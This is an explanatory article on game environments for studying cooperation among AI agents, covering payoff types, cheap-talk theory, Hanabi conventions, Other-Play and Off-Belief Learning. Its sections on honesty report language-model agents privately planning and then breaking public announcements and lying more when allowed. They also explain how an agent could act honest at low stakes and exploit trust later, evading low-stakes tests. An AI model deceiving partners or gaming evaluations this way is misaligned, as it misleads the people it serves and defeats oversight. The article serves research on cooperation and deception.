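# How Game Environments Shape the Social Dispositions of AI Agents

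## The kinds of games used to study cooperation between AI agents

Researchers mostly use games to study how AI agents cooperate. An agent here is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, and a game is any situation in which one participant's result depends on what the others do. The games range from card games and cooking simulations to negotiations in ordinary language. Each game's rules, partners or opponents, and scoring make up an environment, or testbed, in which researchers train or test agents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the name Cooperative AI for research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare.

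### From shared goals to pure conflict

Games are classified by their payoffs, the scores that players receive. In a fully cooperative game, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, as when robots move stock around a single warehouse and every order filled counts for all of them. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so a player can gain only if another loses, as in chess. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Families who fish the same lake, for example, each want a large catch today, but they all want fish to be left next year. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum and the source of the warehouse and lake examples, classes virtually all dealings between people as mixed-motive.

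*VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of ten games for testing models that read images as well as text, defines the same three categories using the rewards of the n players, R₁ to Rₙ. In a cooperative game, the rewards are always equal (R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ). In a competitive game, they always sum to zero (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = 0). In a mixed-motive game, neither condition always holds.

Mixed-motive games, which lie between pure common interest and pure conflict, are by far the largest group. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two moves each, counting only differences in how players rank the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) drew 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs and found very few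 in which the players' combined payoff was nearly the same for every outcome. Mixed-motive games also differ in their balance of cooperation and competition. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for these games, treats that balance as a setting that can be adjusted from team play to zero-sum play.

Hanabi and Overcooked are fully cooperative games. In Hanabi, a card game, players see every hand but their own and earn one joint score. In Overcooked, cooks in one kitchen earn a joint reward for the dishes they deliver. Bargaining games are mixed-motive, because the players want different deals but would do better with most deals than with none. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over a map of Europe, is zero-sum as a whole, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* notes that it contains mixed-motive subgames throughout. *Learning to Play* (2026),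 a book on games and machine learning, instead lists Diplomacy among the collaborative games, a label that fits much of the play but not the final scoring.

### Equilibria, improvements and learning

Most of the vocabulary comes from a few small games. In each one below, two players, Row and Column, choose between two moves at the same time. The payoffs are from Dafoe and colleagues, with Row's listed first.

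| Game | First move / second move | Both choose first | Row first, Column second | Row second, Column first | Both choose second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate / defect | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | stag / hare | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | swerve / straight | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| One-sided assurance | project C / project D | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

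A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player half a point more whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get nothing. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from joint defection to joint cooperation is a Pareto improvement, but neither player can bring it about alone. Game theorists call such situations social dilemmas. Researchers compare outcomes for the whole group using a measure of social welfare, usually the sum or the product of the payoffs. The product is zero if any player gets nothing, so it penalises outcomes that leave somebody out.

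A zero-sum game allows no Pareto improvement, since every gain is someone's loss. This rules out cooperation between two players, but in a game with three or more, two players can both gain at the expense of a third. Hughes and colleagues show this with a game they call Matching, in which three players each pick one of two actions and divide one point. If all pick the same action, each gets a third. If one player picks differently from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half each. If one player always repeats the same action, the other two would do best to switch together, but a player who switches alone gets nothing. Forming this alliance is itself a social dilemma. When Hughes and colleagues sampled 1,000 random three-player games with two actions, 54% contained a dilemma of this sort.

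They then let agents learn the game by reinforcement learning. Nobody tells the agent which moves are right. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for turning observations into actions) so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Formally, it tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, 0.99 in these experiments, that makes later rewards count slightly less. When several agents learn at once, each one's reward also depends on the others, whose policies keep changing. In Matching, the learners ended up copying the stubborn player and earning a third of a point each, unless they started out allied.

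The easiest way to give a learning agent someone to play with is self-play, in which the agent trains with or against copies of itself. This is well justified in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff against any opponent. In other games there is no such guarantee, because the best move depends on the partner. Copies of one agent can also settle into conventions, which are shared habits that give a move or message a meaning the rules do not give it. To test whether a skill carries over to new partners, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

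### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what an agent can do, while a disposition, or propensity, is what it tends to do when it has a choice. For example, an agent may be very good at deception, which means causing another agent to hold a false belief in order to gain by it, but rarely deceive anyone. Another agent may never deceive anyone only because it cannot keep a false story straight. Cecilia Elena Tilli uses deception as the clear case of this difference in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, and warns testers that an agent too weak to pursue its own goals can look cooperative, which may give false reassurance.

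More of a capability helps an agent succeed, or at least does no harm, but too much or too little of a disposition can cause failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on this fact. In its model, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task climbs steadily as its capability rises past the task's difficulty. For a disposition, the model multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill-shaped curve with an "ideal band" between a lower and an upper limit.

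Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, apply the scheme to cooperativeness. Their scale runs from −3, an agent that refuses joint work even when refusal means its own destruction, to +3, extreme over-cooperation. The "strategic collaborator" is at zero and joins in when joint work raises the expected value, but declines otherwise. In one sample task, an agent and its partner share a batch of files, and the best split is 50 each. An agent that takes on 90 to spare its partner risks crashing the system and fails the task.

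A low score for cooperation can therefore have different causes. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave language models tasks in which they lost nothing by helping others. Some models still failed to help, even under explicit instructions to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes did worse. Small incentives changed the behaviour of models that understood the task but withheld help, while an explicit protocol improved the performance of models that had trouble carrying out the task. These findings fit poorly with the remark in *Mixed Motive Settings* that current language models are very accommodating. *CoopEval*, a benchmark built on four social dilemmas, also found that recent models consistently defect when the game is played only once, so the remark no longer holds as a general description.

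An agent that always cooperates does badly against defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it loses half a point in every round while the defector gains 1.5. Researchers use the term exploitability for how much others can gain at an agent's expense by departing from cooperative play. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, gives an agent that always cooperates as an example of one hardly anybody would deploy, and asks for dispositions that lead to mutual benefit even when exploiters are present. There is also a commercial reason to avoid such an agent, since most people choosing an assistant to negotiate for them would want one that looks after their interests.

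Cooperation can also harm people outside the cooperating group. Dafoe and colleagues give the examples of firms that coordinate their prices and students who share answers during an exam.

### Four cooperative capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues sort the skills that cooperation requires under four headings, and the miniature games in the table show what each one contributes.

**Understanding** means properly taking into account the consequences of one's actions, how others will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. In the one-sided assurance game, two researchers each choose a project. Row only wants to work on the same project as Column, while Column does better with project C whatever Row does. If Row knows this, both choose C and get 1 each. If Row wrongly expects Column to choose D, Row chooses D and gets nothing, while Column gets 0.5. The failure comes from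 Row's mistaken belief rather than a conflict of interest. Knowledge of another's beliefs and weaknesses can also be used against them, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* describes many cooperative capabilities as dual-use.

**Communication** matters when knowing the payoffs is not enough. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria, and a player who hunts stag alone loses 1.2. If a player says "stag" and the partner believes it, the partner has a reason to hunt stag, and the first player then does best by keeping their word. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), one-word messages between language models in a four-player Stag Hunt raised coordination from 0% to 48.3%, though the group still failed to coordinate more often than not. Coordinating through talk is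 harder in Chicken because each driver wants the other to swerve, so one may announce "straight" and the other may pretend not to hear. Negotiation combines features of both games, since the parties need to exchange information about what they want but also have reasons to misstate it.

**Commitment** is the ability to make promises and threats that others can rely on. In Chicken, if one driver visibly cannot turn the wheel, the other swerves, because swerving earns 0.5 and going straight earns 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate is useless, because the other player does better by defecting. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does gives that player a reason to cooperate, since cooperating now earns 1 and defecting earns 0. Contracts can make such promises reliable, and so can a reputation worth protecting.

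**Institutions** are the surrounding rules and expectations, from the habit of driving on one side of the road to courts and constitutions. Some work by linking one round of a game to the next. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats without a known end and one player follows tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's previous move. With the payoffs in the table, the other player does best to keep cooperating as long as the next round counts for at least a third as much as the present one. Defecting still gives a higher payoff in any single round, but the tit-for-tat player responds by defecting in the next.

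No single type of game exercises every part of cooperation. Hanabi requires a great deal of understanding and communication, but its players have no motive to break a promise, so commitments add little. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player is better off ignoring any message the opponent wants to send.

### Three ways an environment can matter

A game environment can shape agents directly through training, by rewarding some behaviour and so making it more frequent. The effect is not always what the designers intended. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* tested a curriculum, a planned sequence of training games, and found that sequences emphasising games with defection as the equilibrium could leave agents with "learned pessimism" and worse performance. Whether a different sequence would have helped remains open.

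In testing, by contrast, the agent stays the same and the environment affects which behaviour researchers observe. A language model with no training in Diplomacy may still betray an ally when it plays the game. Designers can also build a test to encourage cooperation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes scenarios in which an agent can reach its own goal only by finding gains that others share. The designers modelled the other players on familiar human types, including the naive altruist, the stubborn player and the conditional cooperator. Good results in these scenarios are evidence that an agent can cooperate with such players, but weaker evidence of what it would do where betrayal is rewarded.

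The last way games influence agents is through researchers, who develop methods that do well on a benchmark once it is easy to install and others report scores on it. According to *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), two popular software libraries, PyMARL and EPyMARL, led researchers on fully cooperative learning to concentrate on a few benchmarks, chiefly one based on the combat game StarCraft and one on football. This raised doubts about whether the resulting algorithms work elsewhere. *Coopetition-Gym v1* reports that benchmarks for learning agents have mostly been either fully cooperative or strictly competitive. Mixed-motive games have had less systematic coverage, although supply chains, joint ventures and open-source coalitions all have that structure. A game can influence even agents that never played it, because their developers use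 methods that did well on it.

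## How payoffs decide whether honesty or deception is rewarded

An agent that learns from reward alone will tell the truth if true messages have tended to earn it more reward than false ones. Which kind earns more depends on how the listener responds, and a listener that also learns from reward will respond according to how often such messages turn out to be true. In small games, we can work out the outcome with a few lines of arithmetic.

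### What free messages can convey

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points out that such messages still affect payoffs indirectly, because people act on them. In its example, a firm must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows her ability. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability even when hers is low, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

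*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between these extremes. In the standard version of the model, a sender sees a number ω, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks an action a. The receiver's payoff is −(a − ω)², so the receiver wants the action to match ω. The sender's payoff is −(a − ω − b)², so the sender wants the action to exceed ω by b, a bias that both players know.

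Exact reports are not stable in this game. If the receiver believed them, the sender would add b. If the receiver then subtracted b, the sender would add 2b, and so on. Vague messages can be stable because the only available exaggeration may move the receiver's action further than the sender wants. Suppose b = 0.12. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals only whether ω is below or above 0.26, and the receiver picks the middle of that interval, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, so the sender is indifferent between the two reports. The sender prefers to report "low" for any ω below 0.26 and "high" for any ω above it.

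Each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it, so N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At most seven fit when b is 0.01, three when it is 0.08 and two when it is 0.12. Once b reaches 0.25, only one fits and the messages convey no information. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

Every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores every message. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie, but this equilibrium is a more realistic danger for learning agents that start without a language. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, conclude that messages can be useful only if they already have some meaning from outside the game or from earlier rounds.

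Language models, which already have a language, reveal much more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) tested eight of them as senders at five levels of bias. The models typically reported a precise number, ω + b, which is the true value plus their own bias. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the messages scored 0.82 at b = 0.12, where the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or the sender's own payoff. However, when the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the models built for step-by-step reasoning named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. These models could be strategically vague, but they showed little disposition to be so without that information.

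The senders' exaggeration gained them nothing, because the receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure that learned to subtract b. A person who took the reported number literally would have ended up b too high. Further training on these payoffs would probably erode the habit of exaggerating by b, since a sender can get exactly the action it wants from this receiver by reporting ω + 2b.

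### Deception pays where most messages are true

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows what the sender wants, but receivers often have to guess. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be hidden on the left or the right. A sender sees where it is and sends the message "left" or "right" to a receiver. The receiver then chooses a side, and gets 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. An aligned sender also gets 1 when the receiver chooses correctly, while an opposed sender gets 1 when the receiver chooses incorrectly. The receiver knows only the probability p that the sender is aligned.

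| Probability p that the sender is aligned | Receiver's best response | Receiver's average payoff | Aligned sender's payoff | Opposed sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | believe the message | 1 | 1 | – |
| 0.8 | believe the message | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | ignore the message | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | ignore the message | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

When p = 1, the game is fully cooperative. Honesty earns both players 1, and a lie would cost both of them the prize.

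When p = 0, the game is zero-sum. A sender who always lied would help the receiver as much as an honest one, because the receiver could choose the opposite side. The sender therefore does best to send messages unrelated to the truth, which leaves the receiver to guess, and each averages 0.5. Lying gains the sender nothing, and Eilat and Neeman (2023) make the general point that a receiver who does not believe the sender cannot be deceived.

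When p = 0.8, believing the message makes the receiver right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so believing is the correct policy. An opposed sender then gets 1 by lying and 0 by telling the truth. If the receiver ignored messages, the opposed sender would average 0.5, so the other senders' honesty doubles the liar's payoff.

The change comes at p = 0.5. Below that point, if opposed senders always lied, most messages would be false and the receiver would do better to choose the opposite side. Opposed senders therefore have to tell the truth often enough that messages carry no information. The receiver then ignores the messages, so aligned senders average only 0.5 even though they tell the truth.

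If a single agent plays all the roles many times at p = 0.8, it will learn from the rewards to believe messages, to tell the truth when its interests match the receiver's, and to lie when they conflict. This happens even if the scoring doesn't explicitly reward deception. Raising p to 0.99 makes occasions for lying rarer, but each lie still earns the full point. Deception is rewarded where trust is mostly warranted, so a mixed-motive environment trains agents both to trust others and to exploit their trust.

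Blume and colleagues use a definition from the economist Joel Sobel to discuss whether this receiver can be deceived even though it knows that one message in five is false. Under that definition, a sender deceives if its message leads to an action that is worse for the receiver than the action another message would have produced. The opposed sender's lie fits the definition because it leads the receiver to choose the wrong side.

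### Repetition, reputation and punishment

Suppose the same two players play repeatedly, and the receiver learns after each round where the prize was and never again believes a sender who has lied. If every prize is worth the same, a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's should still lie in the first round. Lying earns the sender 1 in that round and 0.5 on average in each later round, while telling the truth earns it nothing in that round and only postpones the lie.

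The answer can change when the prizes are unequal. If two rounds have prizes of 1 and 10, a sender who lies first gets 1 and then averages 5, for a total of 6. A sender who tells the truth first and lies second gets 0 and then 10. Waiting to lie is better whenever the second prize is worth more than twice the first. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models relationships of this kind, in which people become credible by reliably providing accurate information, and identifies situations in which they benefit from exploiting that reputation. In the low-stakes round of the example, the opposed sender behaves exactly like the aligned one, so testing AI agents only at low stakes may not distinguish the two.

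Repeating a game supports lasting honesty only if the speaker benefits from continued cooperation, as both players do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, a promise to cooperate is worthless because, as Farrell and Rabin note, a player who plans to defect would also want the other player to believe it. If the rounds repeat without a known end and the other player answers defection with defection, as in tit-for-tat, a player can score higher by keeping the promise than by breaking it.

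Players in a repeated game have less reason to cooperate if they know which round is last. Neither can be punished after that round, so both defect. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens, neither can use the threat of defection to enforce cooperation in the round before, and the same argument runs back to the first round. Agents that learn by trial and error may not reason that far ahead, but they can still discover that breaking a promise near the end goes unpunished. Announcing the number of rounds can therefore change how honest the agents appear.

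People protect their credibility when they expect to need it later. In an investment experiment reported in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders had private information about returns and often gained more from investment than their followers. They held back some advice to invest that might have been profitable, so that followers would keep trusting them. Reputation also affected language-model agents in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), which used a game about managing sustainability. Declaring future plans helped the group but also let agents mislead their neighbours. Agents lied more when explicitly allowed to deceive, while a record of past actions made the lies less effective.

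Concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser lie. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an adviser who wants what the decision maker wants but worries about seeming biased towards one option. The adviser may then recommend the other option against the evidence, and if the worry is strong enough, the advice conveys no information. A training environment that rewards agents for looking trustworthy may therefore teach them to protect their reputation instead of reporting honestly.

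### Contracts and additional players

An enforceable contract changes the payoffs directly. In the prize game with p = 0.8, suppose a sender can sign an agreement to pay a fine if its message proves false. An opposed sender who signs and lies gets 1 minus the fine. One who refuses to sign reveals its type, so the receiver guesses and the sender averages 0.5. A fine above 0.5 therefore keeps opposed senders from signing, while aligned senders still sign because they tell the truth and never pay the fine. The receiver's average rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If every sender has to sign, the fine must exceed 1 for an opposed sender to prefer telling the truth.

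Fining deception works only if someone can later establish what was true and collect the fine. The rules of Diplomacy provide no such enforcement, which leaves room for betrayal. Designers can also change the scoring, as some do in negotiation games.

Consulting more senders can help even without a contract. If the receiver in the prize game asks three senders, each independently aligned with probability 0.8, and follows the majority, it is right 89.6% of the time. An opposed sender who lies succeeds only if at least one of the other two also lies, which happens 36% of the time. The opposed sender still does better by lying than by telling the truth, but it earns less than the 0.5 it would average if the receiver guessed. The calculation fails if the opposed senders can recruit each other or if all three senders run on the same developer's model. Blume and colleagues describe a related result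 by Krishna and Morgan for Crawford and Sobel's setting, in which a receiver can learn the truth by playing two biased experts off against each other, provided the biases are not too large.

A larger audience can make honest communication easier or harder. Suppose a sender gets 1 if receiver A is wrong and 2 if receiver B is right. In private, it would mislead A and inform B, so A would learn to ignore its messages. In public, it must send both the same message, and both can believe it because the sender gets 2 for telling the truth and only 1 for lying. If the two payoffs are swapped, the sender gets more for lying, and the public message becomes useless to B as well as A. Farrell and Gibbons, whose analysis Blume and colleagues summarise, call the first case one-sided discipline and the second subversion.

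### Language models in repeated games with messages

These calculations show which behaviour the payoffs favour over time. But language models start a game with habits from earlier training, which may not fit those payoffs.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) paired copies of four small open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters). The pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) or Harmony, a game in which cooperating is better for each player whatever the other does. In half of the pairs, both agents sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before each move. The researchers presented every game in six framings, such as business or international relations, and ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game, framing and messaging condition, 19,200 in all. Each pair played ten rounds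 without being told how many there would be.

The agents changed their move between rounds 18.9% of the time with messages and 63.8% without. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 became significantly steadier with messages and five became less steady, all in social or team framings. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative moves rose from 58.6% to 82.1%, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74 per round, where joint cooperation earns 3 each. These results do not contradict the argument that promises are worthless in a single round, because the agents did not know when the game would end.

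It is less clear that the agents were responding to promises. Without messages, most copies of two models, Qwen and Granite, switched moves every round, even in Harmony, where switching makes no sense. Some of the improvement therefore came from reducing this switching. Lorè and colleagues also replayed decisions with the partner's message replaced by unrelated sentences about the sky and the grass, and these steadied the Falcon model's choices about as much as the real messages did. The experiment measured how consistently agents acted, so it doesn't show whether they kept their word.

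The higher rate of cooperation also makes betrayal more profitable. With the payoffs in this experiment, an agent that defected against partners who cooperate 82% of the time would average about 4.3 points a round until they reacted, compared with about 2.5 for cooperating.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether agents do what they announce. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When all five agents ran the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but broke 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must give up some reward for the group to benefit. GPT-5.2 ranged from 15.3% in Weakest Link to 96.7% in the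 Diner's Dilemma, where splitting the bill tempts everyone to order the expensive meal. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already planned the break privately in more than 90% of cases.

Payoffs only partly explain how often agents break their announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the second, while GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% throughout. Not every broken announcement was harmful. Llama 4 Maverick usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left its group better off than GPT-5.2's. In groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as binding and others didn't, which produced payoff gaps in the first round that were still there in the tenth.

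## Hanabi and communication between players with the same goal

When a sender and a receiver want exactly the same thing, neither has a reason to lie, but they can still misunderstand each other. Avoiding misunderstanding is most of the challenge in Hanabi, a card game for two to five players. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI and released free software for running it. Hanabi has since become a popular benchmark for agents that have to cooperate.

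### What a hint can convey

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one other player's hand, for example "your first and third cards are red". Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard recovers one. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card that doesn't fit on any stack. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but gets zero if it loses all three lives.

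Bard and colleagues calculate that players can give at most 27 hints in a game, too few to tell each other the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play. A good hint therefore has to convey more than its literal content.

Suppose the yellow 1 has been played, the red stack is empty, and Alice sees that Bob holds a red 1 and another yellow 1. If she says "1", she points out both cards and Bob can't tell which to play, so she says "red", which points out only the red 1. Taken literally, the hint gives Bob only the card's colour, and if he can see no other red cards, there is only a 30% chance that it is a 1. But if Alice and Bob share the convention of hinting at cards that are ready to play, Bob can work out that it must be the red 1, and he plays it.

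Experienced players also use a move called the finesse. Suppose the white 1 is the only card on the table. Carol holds a red 2, and Bob, who plays before her, has the red 1 as his newest card. Alice tells Carol that she has a 2. Carol assumes it is the white 2, the only 2 that can be played. Bob sees that it is red and that Carol is about to make a mistake. He infers that Alice would give this hint only if he had the red 1, so he plays his newest card, and Carol can then play her red 2.

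The finesse gets two cards played for one token by briefly giving Carol a false belief. It isn't deception in Sobel's sense, because it leads Carol to an action that is good for her. Still, Alice has to predict what Carol will wrongly conclude from a true statement, and a deceiver needs the same skill.

### Private conventions

In self-play, any convention works as long as both copies of the agent follow it. Bard and colleagues found that separate training runs of one algorithm produced different conventions. In one run, a colour hint meant the partner could probably discard their fourth card. In another, the choice of colour indicated which card the partner should play. In two-player games, agents that scored 20 or more with copies of themselves did far worse with each other, and some pairs scored close to zero.

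Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the problem using cross-play. For agents A and B in a two-player game, the cross-play score is

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)],

where J is the expected score and the subscripts show who sits in which seat. They trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method called SAD, using four network designs and three runs of each. The agents averaged 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 with each other. One agent named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

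Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they can work together the first time they are paired. Their developers may agree on a learning algorithm beforehand, but not on conventions.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues explain their solution using a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pick a lever, and both get a reward if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, but nothing distinguishes those levers from each other, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, which both can identify.

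Other-Play finds such choices by training each agent with a partner that may use different labels. It maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the colours can be relabelled in 120 ways, but the ranks keep their names because their order matters. Before each training game, the algorithm draws a relabelling for each agent separately, so one agent may see a card as red while the other sees it as blue. The agents can't rely on a convention such as "red means discard your first card", because the partner may receive the hint as "blue", but they can still use the convention that any hinted card is ready to play.

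Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed at about 24. Without Other-Play, training the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable raised the cross-play score to 17.65. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

Relabelling doesn't remove every private convention. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called. The designers also have to know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

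Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points scored before a team lost its last life. The self-play agent did much worse with people than it had in cross-play, where it averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training.

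Researchers usually test zero-shot coordination by pairing agents trained with the same code but different random seeds, although separate developers would also write different code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut with 11 versions of Other-Play in Yokai, a newer cooperative game. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the shortcut seems sound for this algorithm and game.

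### Off-Belief Learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, developed a method that also prevents conventions like "any colour means play your fifth card". They distinguish what a hint literally establishes, which they call grounded information, from what a player infers about the partner's reasons for giving it. If Alice points out a green card, the card is green whatever she intended. Whether it is also playable depends on her habits. The algorithm controls what agents assume about those habits:

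1. Start with a policy π₀ that chooses moves at random.
2. Train a model to estimate a player's hidden cards, assuming that π₀ made all the moves so far. A random player doesn't choose hints for their usefulness, so a "green" hint shows only that the card is green.
3. Train a policy π₁ to choose the best move given these estimates, assuming that everyone will play π₁ from now on.
4. Replace π₀ with π₁ and repeat. The next policy interprets past hints as coming from a player who tries to be useful, so a "green" hint now suggests a green card worth knowing about.

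The method treats the past and the future differently because a hint is useless if the partner will play at random. Hu and colleagues prove that each round of training has only one solution, so in theory separate runs should arrive at the same policy.

"Off-Belief Learning" illustrates its method with a small game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The pair gets 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light at no cost, pay 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or quit for a payoff of 1. Bob can also quit, for 0.5. Self-play agents use the light, which is a form of cheap talk, but in some runs "on" means cat and in others it means dog. These agents get 10 with a partner that uses the same code and −10 with one that uses the opposite code. Agents trained with one round of Off-Belief Learning remove the barrier and always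 get 5.

In two-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate people's moves in online games:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
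| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 uses no conventions and still scores almost 21. Further levels add about three points, both in self-play and with Clone Bot.

### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have tested Hanabi agents with people. In a 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, agents played with 21 people they had not trained with. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the contest's best agent averaged 16.5 points, four more than an agent trained with off-belief learning.

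Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built artificial players to replace them in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). They trained networks to imitate the moves in 147,621 games from the website hanab.live, then improved the networks through self-play with a penalty for departing from the human style. Entrants to the challenge (AH2AC2) may study 3,079 of the games and then play 1,000 evaluation games with these human proxies over the internet.

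In the two-player game, Off-Belief Learning led the first leaderboard with 21.04, although it had used no human games. A method that trains with a varied population of partners scored 14.01, Other-Play 13.91, and ordinary self-play 10.16. The human proxies averaged 22.76 with each other, less than two points above Off-Belief Learning. However, Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies against people. The website's players also follow a published collection of strategies called the H-Group conventions, so the proxies represent a community of enthusiasts better than they represent people in general.

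Language models started well behind. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) concluded that they could not play properly without further training. On the AH2AC2 leaderboard, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 in the two-player game, or 9.91 when its prompt described the conventions. With either prompt, it scored zero in at least half of its games. It led the three-player game with 14.62, though no off-belief agent was entered.

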